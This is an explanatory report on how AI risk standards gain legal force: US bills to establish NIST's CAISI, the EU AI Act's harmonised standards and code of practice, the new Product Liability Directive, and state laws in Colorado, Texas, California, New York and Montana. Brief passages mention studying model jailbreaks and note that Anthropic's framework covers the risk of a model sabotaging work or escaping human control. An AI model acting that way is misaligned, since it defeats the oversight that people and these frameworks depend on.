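Some details of a hacking test are worth withholding because they could help attackers. But Congress can hardly judge whether to make a framework binding if the public cannot comment on it, and an agency can incorporate a text by reference only if the people it affects can obtain it. An injured person also cannot use an unpublished framework to show what a careful developer would have done. NIST's published drafts are much more likely to gain legal force than an unpublished framework, even though they have no more authority over developers today.

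### How Congress influences voluntary work

Congress can give NIST a task and a deadline, as it did with the AI RMF in 2020. There is usually no penalty for missing the deadline, but it affects what the agency works on first and gives legislators a date to start asking questions.

Congress affects the centre more directly through funding. For fiscal year 2026, it appropriated "up to $10 million" for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a maximum, so the centre may receive less. EA Crux Project's timeline also puts the institute's budget at $10m in March 2024, so the centre's funding seems to have stayed about the same while the models it evaluates became far more capable.

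The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government has too little capacity to deal with extreme risks from advanced AI. It proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities and specialist staff. Without these, the centre must depend more on what developers are willing to provide.

Hiring rules can matter as much as the budget. AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than the normal government scale allows, so Congress sometimes lets an agency hire a few specialists outside the usual rules. A cap on these posts limits how many difficult evaluations the agency can run at once, even if it has money left.

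Legislators can also apply pressure without passing a law. In December 2023, House Science Committee leaders from both parties wrote to NIST's director to ask how the new AI Safety Institute would choose which outside researchers to fund. In January 2026, the committee held a hearing on Trump's action plan and asked in its briefing paper what laws Congress should pass to complement the plan. Letters and hearings oblige officials to explain themselves in public, but they can give an unsatisfactory answer and carry on as before.

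The party that controls a committee has much influence over what goes into a bill. In June 2026 Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a bill on measuring data centres' use of energy and water so that NIST would also study the effects on nearby communities. Rivas said that the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she proposed this, so she did not. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea.

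### The House bill

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for a bill that would put the centre into law. The bill, H.R. 9363, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation CAISI.

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days to establish the centre in NIST and three months to appoint a director. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards for testing them. It would also have to find out whether companies follow those standards and what prevents them from doing so, which nobody knows for the AI RMF.

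The bill gives the centre 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it should concentrate on, based on the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. The bill also lists attacks that the centre should study, such as "model extraction" and "model jailbreaks", without defining them. NIST is already working on a shared vocabulary, and in November 2026 it released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and other systems, with comments due by December 18 (NIST, 2026).

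Suppose a developer signs a voluntary agreement under the bill, and the centre finds that the developer's unreleased model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The centre can tell the developer and warn the National Security Council, but it cannot stop the release, because the bill gives it no regulatory or enforcement powers.

If a company gives the centre information, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the company's related activities, and the centre needs the company's consent to make it public. The rule resembles the one in the 2014 cybersecurity law.

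This protection should make developers more willing to take part, since they would not be handing evidence to a regulator. But the government could learn about a serious danger and be unable to act on it. The protection covers information that the company provides, but it is unclear whether it also covers the results the centre obtains by testing the company's model. The director may publish evaluations, which suggests that at least some results are not confidential. The bill offers no protection from private lawsuits.

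The committee postponed the debate over the centre's funding. The bill authorises $20m a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum for 2026, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m a year, but withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the centre would need. Babin also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

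Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the bill's limit on specialist staff. The bill lets the Secretary hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the Vice President. The centre can employ other people on ordinary terms, but those 15 would have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models and the rest of the centre's work.

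If the bill became law, no president could abolish the centre by executive order during its first five years. After that the law would expire unless Congress renewed it. The bill would do less to protect the centre's independence, because the Secretary would still choose the director, who would have considerable freedom to change priorities.

On the same day, the committee approved several related bills that would have NIST produce voluntary resources for documenting AI models, tracking their flaws, making federal data easier to use for training, and identifying where digital content came from. NIST can start some of this work without a new law. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) reports that the agency published draft templates for documenting models and datasets about five weeks after the committee vote. A statute would make it harder for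 NIST to drop such work when its leaders or budget change.

### The Senate bill and what happens next

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, in the U.S. Senate on February 26, 2026. The other sponsors are Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill would establish the centre within 90 days to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment" of AI systems.

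The House bill focuses on national and economic security, while the Senate bill gives the centre 17 functions, from detecting AI-generated content to listing occupations that need AI training. One function is to catalogue existing evaluation methods and test whether they work, which would be especially useful to anyone writing a law that relies on a test score. The House bill includes a general programme of research on measuring AI but does not specifically provide for this testing.

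The centre would still have to rely on public information or whatever companies volunteer. Its small staff could also struggle to cover so many functions. Neither bill addresses the harder question of whether developers should have to submit their models, though other proposals in Congress do.

The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day Young introduced it. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Neither bill to put the centre into law appears to have passed its chamber by early December. Obernolte has also been working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would put the centre into law and preempt many state AI laws, so agreement on the centre could become tied to the much more contentious issue of preemption.

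Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Congress could still attach their text to a larger bill before then, as it did with the 2020 act that ordered the AI RMF. Otherwise, there will still be no law requiring the centre to exist.

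## 2021 to 2026: the European Union orders standards and gives them legal effect

Congress has kept NIST's work on AI voluntary and left states, regulators and courts to decide what weight it carries. The European Union decides in advance what legal effect its standards will have. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that sell risky AI systems, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, orders standards that explain how to fulfil them. A company that follows one of these harmonised standards gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must start by assuming that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

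The EU has ordered standards and given them legal effect since the 1980s for products such as toys, but the process has been slow for AI. The Commission ordered the AI standards in May 2023, and by late October 2026 it had given legal effect to one of them. By then the EU had postponed most of the duties that the standards were meant to explain.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

The method has five steps:

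1. The law states essential requirements. These describe a result, such as a toy that does not choke a child, and leave the technical details open.
2. The Commission requests standards. It sends the European standards bodies a list of what it needs and a deadline, and they can refuse.
3. The standards bodies write them. For AI, this is the job of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on its drafts.
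4. The Commission assesses each finished standard against its request and the law.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

The presumption starts on the day a standard is cited. The Commission restated this rule in a July 2026 decision under the EU's ecodesign law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Before it is cited, a standard has no special legal effect, even if every national body in Europe has approved it.

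Each citation names a particular edition of a standard. When the standards bodies revise the standard, the new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Under the US toy law, by contrast, a new edition becomes binding unless officials object. The European rule gives officials more control, but a slow Commission can leave companies relying on an old edition.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A company can comply with the law in another way, but it then has to persuade regulators without the presumption of conformity.

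### Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act

Article 40 applies this method to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, a rule the European Commission restated in a draft of its later request ("to the extent that those standards cover those requirements"). A company that follows a standard on data quality therefore isn't presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight. A regulator can also overturn the presumption by showing that the system breaks the law.

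Article 41 provides a fallback if the standards bodies fail. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and these carry the same presumption. Under the act, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, it must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards bodies missed the deadline
- the standard does not comply with the request
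- the standard does not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights

Even then, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications if it expects to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. The standards bodies have missed their deadlines, but as long as they seem close to finishing, the Commission may have to keep waiting. It does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for high-risk AI by early December 2026.

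Common specifications would be harder to ignore than a harmonised standard, because a company that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Applying standards can also spare a company an outside assessment. A company that sells a facial recognition system for identifying people at a distance may assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it must pay a notified body, an outside assessor that a national government has approved. The lack of a standard can therefore be expensive even for a company whose system is safe. Some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice.

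### Article 9: from legal duty to draft standard

Article 9 requires the "provider" of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of what it learns after release, reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

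If the developer of the painkiller chatbot marketed it in the EU as a tool that advises patients on doses, the chatbot would probably count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about painkillers probably would not be high-risk. The dosing tool's developer would have to choose its limit for wrongly approved doses before running the test. NIST's AI RMF allows a developer to raise the limit after a bad result, but doing so would be much harder to defend in the EU.

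Article 9 does not specify whether the limit should be 1% or 20%. The developer decides first, and a notified body or regulator can reject its decision. Once the duty applies, a company that breaks it can be fined up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Under the AI RMF, nobody outside the company can reject its decision or fine it.

To turn Article 9 into a technical standard, the Commission requested specifications for a continuous risk-management process aimed at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It asked for specifications that both companies and regulators could use. Risk management was one of ten subjects in the request, along with data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

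JTC 21 could not simply copy an international standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the EU's standards have to deal with risks to people, whereas existing international work often treats risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives. The brief also calls for requirements clear enough to check. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide what risk is acceptable, so it would meet neither need well.

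The draft standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, on AI risk management ("pr" marks a draft). It has to apply to both hiring software and medical chatbots, so it is unlikely to include a maximum rate of dangerous answers. It could still set out how developers should choose a limit, justify it and record the result. For now, following the draft creates no presumption that a chatbot satisfies Article 9.

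### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

The Commission released a first draft of its request on 20 May 2022, and the standards bodies returned it the next month with amendments and questions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. The Commission adopted the final version on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so JTC 21 had to begin writing standards while legislators were still changing the Act.

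European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that deadline too.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after one successful vote, without the usual second vote. This saves months but removes a late opportunity to object, which matters most to organisations that were already struggling to follow the work.

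The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies in any sector and belongs to a planned set of related standards.

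EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so it covers a company's procedures, not its products. Article 17 requires those procedures to include the risk management that Article 9 requires, but meeting a standard on procedures does not establish that the risk management is good enough.

Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements for AI systems in Articles 8 to 15, which do not include Article 17. A regulator could therefore argue that the only cited standard gives no presumption. The Commission clearly intends the standard to give one, and a 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both groups of articles, but legislators left the original sentence unchanged.

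On 21 October 2026, the Parliament's researchers reported that JTC 21 was still developing the other standards. JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how the standards fit together, but following the guide "will not lead to presumption of conformity", according to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*.

### The Digital Omnibus changes the dates

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to begin.

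| High-risk systems | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. Another is that some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the act.

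The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, or 12 months after for Annex I products, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The dates in the table would have been only the latest possible start dates. Private committees could therefore have influenced when a public law took effect by working faster or slower. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standard for Article 9 is unfinished. In that case, companies would have to comply without the presumption.

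For some systems the delay may be permanent, because the act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later makes significant changes to the design. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design may never have to satisfy Article 9. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

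The Omnibus may also narrow Article 9 for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where another product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's duties in those cases. Makers of medical chatbots might then manage some risks under the medical device rules instead. For machinery, the Omnibus moves the AI requirements into the machinery law.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

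Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Duties for companies that develop these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice instead.

Independent experts drafted the code with comments from AI companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for the most capable models, which could pose what the act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that signs this chapter promises to identify these risks, test its models for them and decide in advance how it will judge whether they are acceptable. As in Article 9, the company proposes the threshold itself, but it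 must justify its choice to the Commission.

Some of the commitments need interpretation. Under Commitment 8, for example, a company must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system functions. The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published a report on this 15 months after the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that part most needs clarifying, and it provides a detailed checklist.

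Signing the code proves only that a company has made a commitment. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission takes the commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission can therefore find that a signatory broke the law without first overturning a presumption in its favour.

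Refusing to sign does not prove a violation either, but a company that refuses has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

The AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how it was deciding whether to do this, according to Digital Policy Alert. Five months later the Omnibus removed this power. The Commission now only publishes its opinion on whether the code is adequate.

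| Document | Who writes it | Presumption of conformity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Yes, once the Commission cites it | One cited, on quality management |
| Common specification | The Commission | Yes | None apparent |
| Code of practice | Independent experts | No | In use for general-purpose models |

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

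Engineers have long decided how strong a toy must be, but Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Statisticians can measure the gap and its uncertainty, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. If a private committee put a permitted gap in a harmonised standard, companies that stayed within it would be presumed to comply with the law.

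Defenders of the system reply that the committee does not make the final decision. The AI Act remains the legal test, and the Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard or replace it with common specifications. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard. These safeguards work only if officials notice a standard's weaknesses, which requires expertise in both AI and fundamental rights.

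Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group objected that the standards bodies did not have to identify the people working on the AI standards or publish minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

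Anjinho asked the Commission what criteria it would use to review the standards, whether its staff had the necessary expertise, and whether it would replace deficient standards with its own specifications. According to the European Ombudsman's questions, the Commission had told the complainant that participants share the minutes among themselves and that personal data and copyright prevented their publication.

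On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision describes the Commission's review of standards as "meaningful" and notes its efforts to involve civil society more. The decision supports the Commission's account of how it supervises the work, but it is weaker evidence about the standards themselves, because the Commission had cited only one of them.

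Civil society groups can take part in JTC 21. Seventeen organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies, have partner or liaison status and can comment on drafts, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the national standards bodies cast the votes. The work also takes years, and a charity may struggle to spare one employee for it when a large company can pay several.

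### Two cases about standards as law

People who want to read the AI standards usually have to pay. The German standards body DIN sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). A large developer can easily afford that, but the cost adds up for a small company that needs the whole set, or for a charity that wants to check the standards.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the status of harmonised standards in two important cases. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose after a builder bought crushed stone to go under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

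The Court held that it could. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised its development and cited it in the Official Journal. But the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was fit for its purpose under the sales contract. So a presumption that helps a product reach the market does not necessarily protect the seller in a private lawsuit.

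The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, which was also fighting the US standards bodies over copyright, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them about toys. The Commission refused because of copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Relying on *James Elliott*, it reasoned that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, people need to be able to find out what they require, and it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. This should help anyone who asks the Commission for a copy of EN 18286. But the Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to publish them online for free, so the standards bodies still sell them.

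The ruling also covers only finished standards. The European Ombudsman pointed out to the Commission that the Court did not decide whether the public has a similar right to see minutes and lists of participants. The public may therefore be able to obtain the final rule on acceptable risk without being able to find out who argued for it.

### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act lets regulators punish companies but does not itself compensate people who are hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market from then on. A 1985 directive still applies to older products.

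The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and lost or corrupted data. Discrimination alone does not count, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system would need to rely on another law.

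A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This can be very hard to prove about an AI model, so the directive requires courts to presume a defect in some circumstances. These include when the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, and when it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

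Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

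Suppose the painkiller chatbot goes on sale in the EU in 2029, and a man damages his liver by following its advice to take 2,000 mg at once. Article 9 requires the developer to assess the risk of wrong doses, but the developer never did. If the man proves this, the court should presume that the chatbot was defective. It will also presume that the defect caused his injury if liver damage is typical of that kind of defect. The developer can still try to overturn both presumptions, for instance with records showing that the chatbot gave him the correct limit.

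If the developer had instead followed a harmonised standard for Article 9, the man would find it much harder to prove a breach of the article. But he would not need to prove one, because he could argue that people are entitled to expect a medical chatbot not to approve twice the maximum dose. The developer could offer its compliance as evidence of safety, but the court might still find the chatbot defective.

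The directive has a defence for products whose defect results from complying with legal requirements. It helps a company that had no lawful way to make the product safer. A harmonised standard is voluntary, so the developer could have added a check on single doses and probably cannot use this defence. Another defence, which member states can restrict, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue here because researchers have already published tests that reveal dosing errors.

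Because of the postponement of the AI Act, Article 9 will not yet apply to the chatbot if it goes on sale in 2027, and the man cannot use a breach of that article to establish a defect. He would have to rely on the existing medical device rules or prove the defect in another way. The exemption for systems already on the market could leave him in the same position years later if the developer never significantly changes the design.

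## 2024 to 2026: state laws that refer to AI risk standards

Unlike the European Commission, American states have generally not checked AI risk standards before giving them legal effect. Their statutes name the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, or mention standards in general, and the legal effect ranges from a duty to publish a description to a complete defence against penalties. A company that follows one framework everywhere can therefore be in a different legal position in each state.

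Colorado passed the first state law that refers to AI risk standards in 2024. Montana, Texas, California and New York followed in 2025, and Illinois passed a law on frontier developers in 2026. By then Colorado had replaced its act with one that does not mention standards.

### Colorado's 2024 act: a duty, a presumption and a defence

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on May 17, 2024. It was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which roughly means unlawful unequal treatment from using an AI system. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The act had separate rules for developers, which build these systems, and deployers, which use them.

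The text that the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed required deployers to run a programme to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The programme had to "be reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, as well as the deployer's size, how it used AI and the sensitivity of its data. A deployer therefore had to take a framework into account but could depart from it if the programme was still reasonable. This is looser than Fryc's description of the provision as a requirement to align with one of the frameworks. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme if they met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

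The act also contained a rebuttable presumption that a deployer used reasonable care if it carried out its duties under the act and followed any rules from the attorney general.

The affirmative defence was for companies that had broken the act, and it was harder to obtain. A developer or deployer had to prove both of these things:

- It had discovered and cured the violation because of an internal review, red-teaming, or feedback that it had encouraged users or deployers to give.
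- It was "otherwise in compliance with" a suitable framework.

The act joined the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "or" in its provision on the deployer's risk programme but with "and" in the defence, so a company that relied on these two documents for the defence had to comply with both. It could instead use another recognised framework whose standards were at least equivalent to the act's requirements, or one that the attorney general had designated.

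To use the defence, a company had to discover its violation in one of the listed ways as well as follow a framework. A company that complied fully with both documents but learned of its violation from a journalist could not use the defence. The act also did not define "cure". If a hiring tool had been rejecting women unfairly, the company would clearly have to fix the tool, but it is less clear whether the company would also have to reconsider the women it had already turned down.

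Another clause exempted any system that a company built or used "in compliance with standards established by a federal agency", if those standards were at least roughly as strict as the act. NIST is a federal agency, so a company could have argued that following the AI RMF exempted it altogether. That argument looks weak, because the company would have had to prove that the AI RMF was strict enough, and if it succeeded, the much narrower defence would have had little purpose.

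### What Colorado kept in 2026

Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature moved the date to June 30. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

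The Colorado legislature was already reconsidering its 2024 law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's postponement of its own act. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "It was pretty aggressive." Governor Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026.

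The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO or any recognised framework. The legislature dropped the mandatory risk programme, the presumption of reasonable care and the affirmative defence. It also dropped the impact assessments, which would have required deployers to analyse the risk of discrimination at least once a year.

It kept the rule that only the attorney general can enforce the law, along with revised versions of some rights for the people affected. A company must tell them when automated technology will influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. They can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision.

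The new law gives companies a chance to fix violations instead of a defence. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company has 60 days to fix it before the state can sue. A company does not need to follow any framework to qualify, but the attorney general can refuse the 60 days to one that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This arrangement expires in 2030. The law also states that complying with it is not a defence under any other law.

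The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not repeal the 2024 act before then. The old duties therefore seem to have been legally in force from June 30, 2026, although the state was not enforcing them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could also delay the new law. No court appears to have decided whether any company qualified for the original defence.

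Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the state has brought under the new law, how many companies it gave time to cure a violation, and how many of them failed to do so. The numbers may be small, because the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

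### Texas: a defence without a duty

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025). It prohibits a short list of practices, most of them defined by intent, such as building AI in order to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. It does not require companies to have a risk programme.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. If the company does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not. Violations that continue carry further daily penalties.

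Fryc summarises the Texas defence as one for companies that comply with the AI RMF. The enrolled text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* instead names NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI RMF that deals with risks from systems such as chatbots. The profile matters in only one of the situations in which the defence is available.

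A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also have "substantially" complied with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

A company that discovers a violation by red-teaming therefore has a defence even if nobody there has read a NIST document. But following the Generative AI Profile in full does not give a company a defence if a customer's lawyer reports the violation to the attorney general before the company discovers it. Because an internal review often includes some testing, a company that has followed no framework could try to claim the defence by describing its review as a test.

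Unlike Colorado's defence, the Texas clause does not mention curing the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation through testing, did nothing about it for the 60 days and then went to court. A judge might well reject that reading, since it would give such companies no reason to fix violations within the 60 days.

It is also unclear who would need the defence, since a company can hardly "discover" that it intended to discriminate. The defence would make more sense if managers learned that one team had done something prohibited without their knowledge.

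The act also presumes that everyone "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", whether or not they followed a standard. But none of the prohibitions depends on reasonable care, so this presumption probably has little effect.

As of early December 2026, no reported case appears to show a company using the Texas defence. The act may still have had an effect, because a company that cures a violation within 60 days avoids a lawsuit, and the public may never hear about the dispute.

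### California and New York: disclosing what a company does with standards

California's SB 53 became law in 2025 and deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing these risks, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025).

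The framework must describe how the company "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the California Legislature's abstract. A summary from the office of the Governor of California (2025) describes this as explaining how the company "has incorporated" them, which suggests that every developer must adopt some standards. The statute's wording is weaker. A developer could make the required disclosure by writing that it had studied the AI RMF and decided not to use it.

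But the developer must also comply with its own framework. If it commits to testing each model with a particular NIST method, that method becomes binding, and skipping the test is a violation even if nobody is hurt. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1m per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care", but the law does not specify how much care is required.

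Developers have published frameworks under SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's December 2025 framework covers cyberattacks, weapons that could kill many people, and the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes human control.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was about wording that OpenAI had written and could change. OpenAI would have had less control over the meaning of an outside standard.

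New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar provision. According to Fryc, the amended act requires large frontier developers to disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards. Neither state's wording ("approach" or "handle") requires developers to use a particular standard, and neither provision names NIST or ISO.

Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. Fryc describes two other Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, that would have gone beyond disclosure by requiring developers to implement a framework that incorporates outside standards. Officials writing rules under these bills would have had to consider the same standards.

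### Montana: a narrow duty

Montana's SB 212 applies when AI controls critical infrastructure, such as a power station. The deployer must have a risk management policy that "considers" outside standards, including the AI RMF. As under Colorado's 2024 act, a deployer can consider a standard and still decide not to follow part of it. Montana does not offer deployers a defence in return for considering the standards.

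| Law | Operative words | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024, risk programme | "reasonable considering" | Duty on deployers | Not enforced; replaced from January 2027 |
| Colorado 2024, defence | "otherwise in compliance with" | Affirmative defence, if the company also found and cured the violation | Not enforced; replaced from January 2027 |
| Colorado 2026 | None | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
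| Texas | "substantially complies with" | Defence for a violation found by internal review | In force |
| California | "approaches" | Duty to disclose, and to follow the published framework | In force |
| New York | "handle" | Duty to disclose | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Montana | "considers" | Duty on deployers of AI in critical infrastructure | In force |

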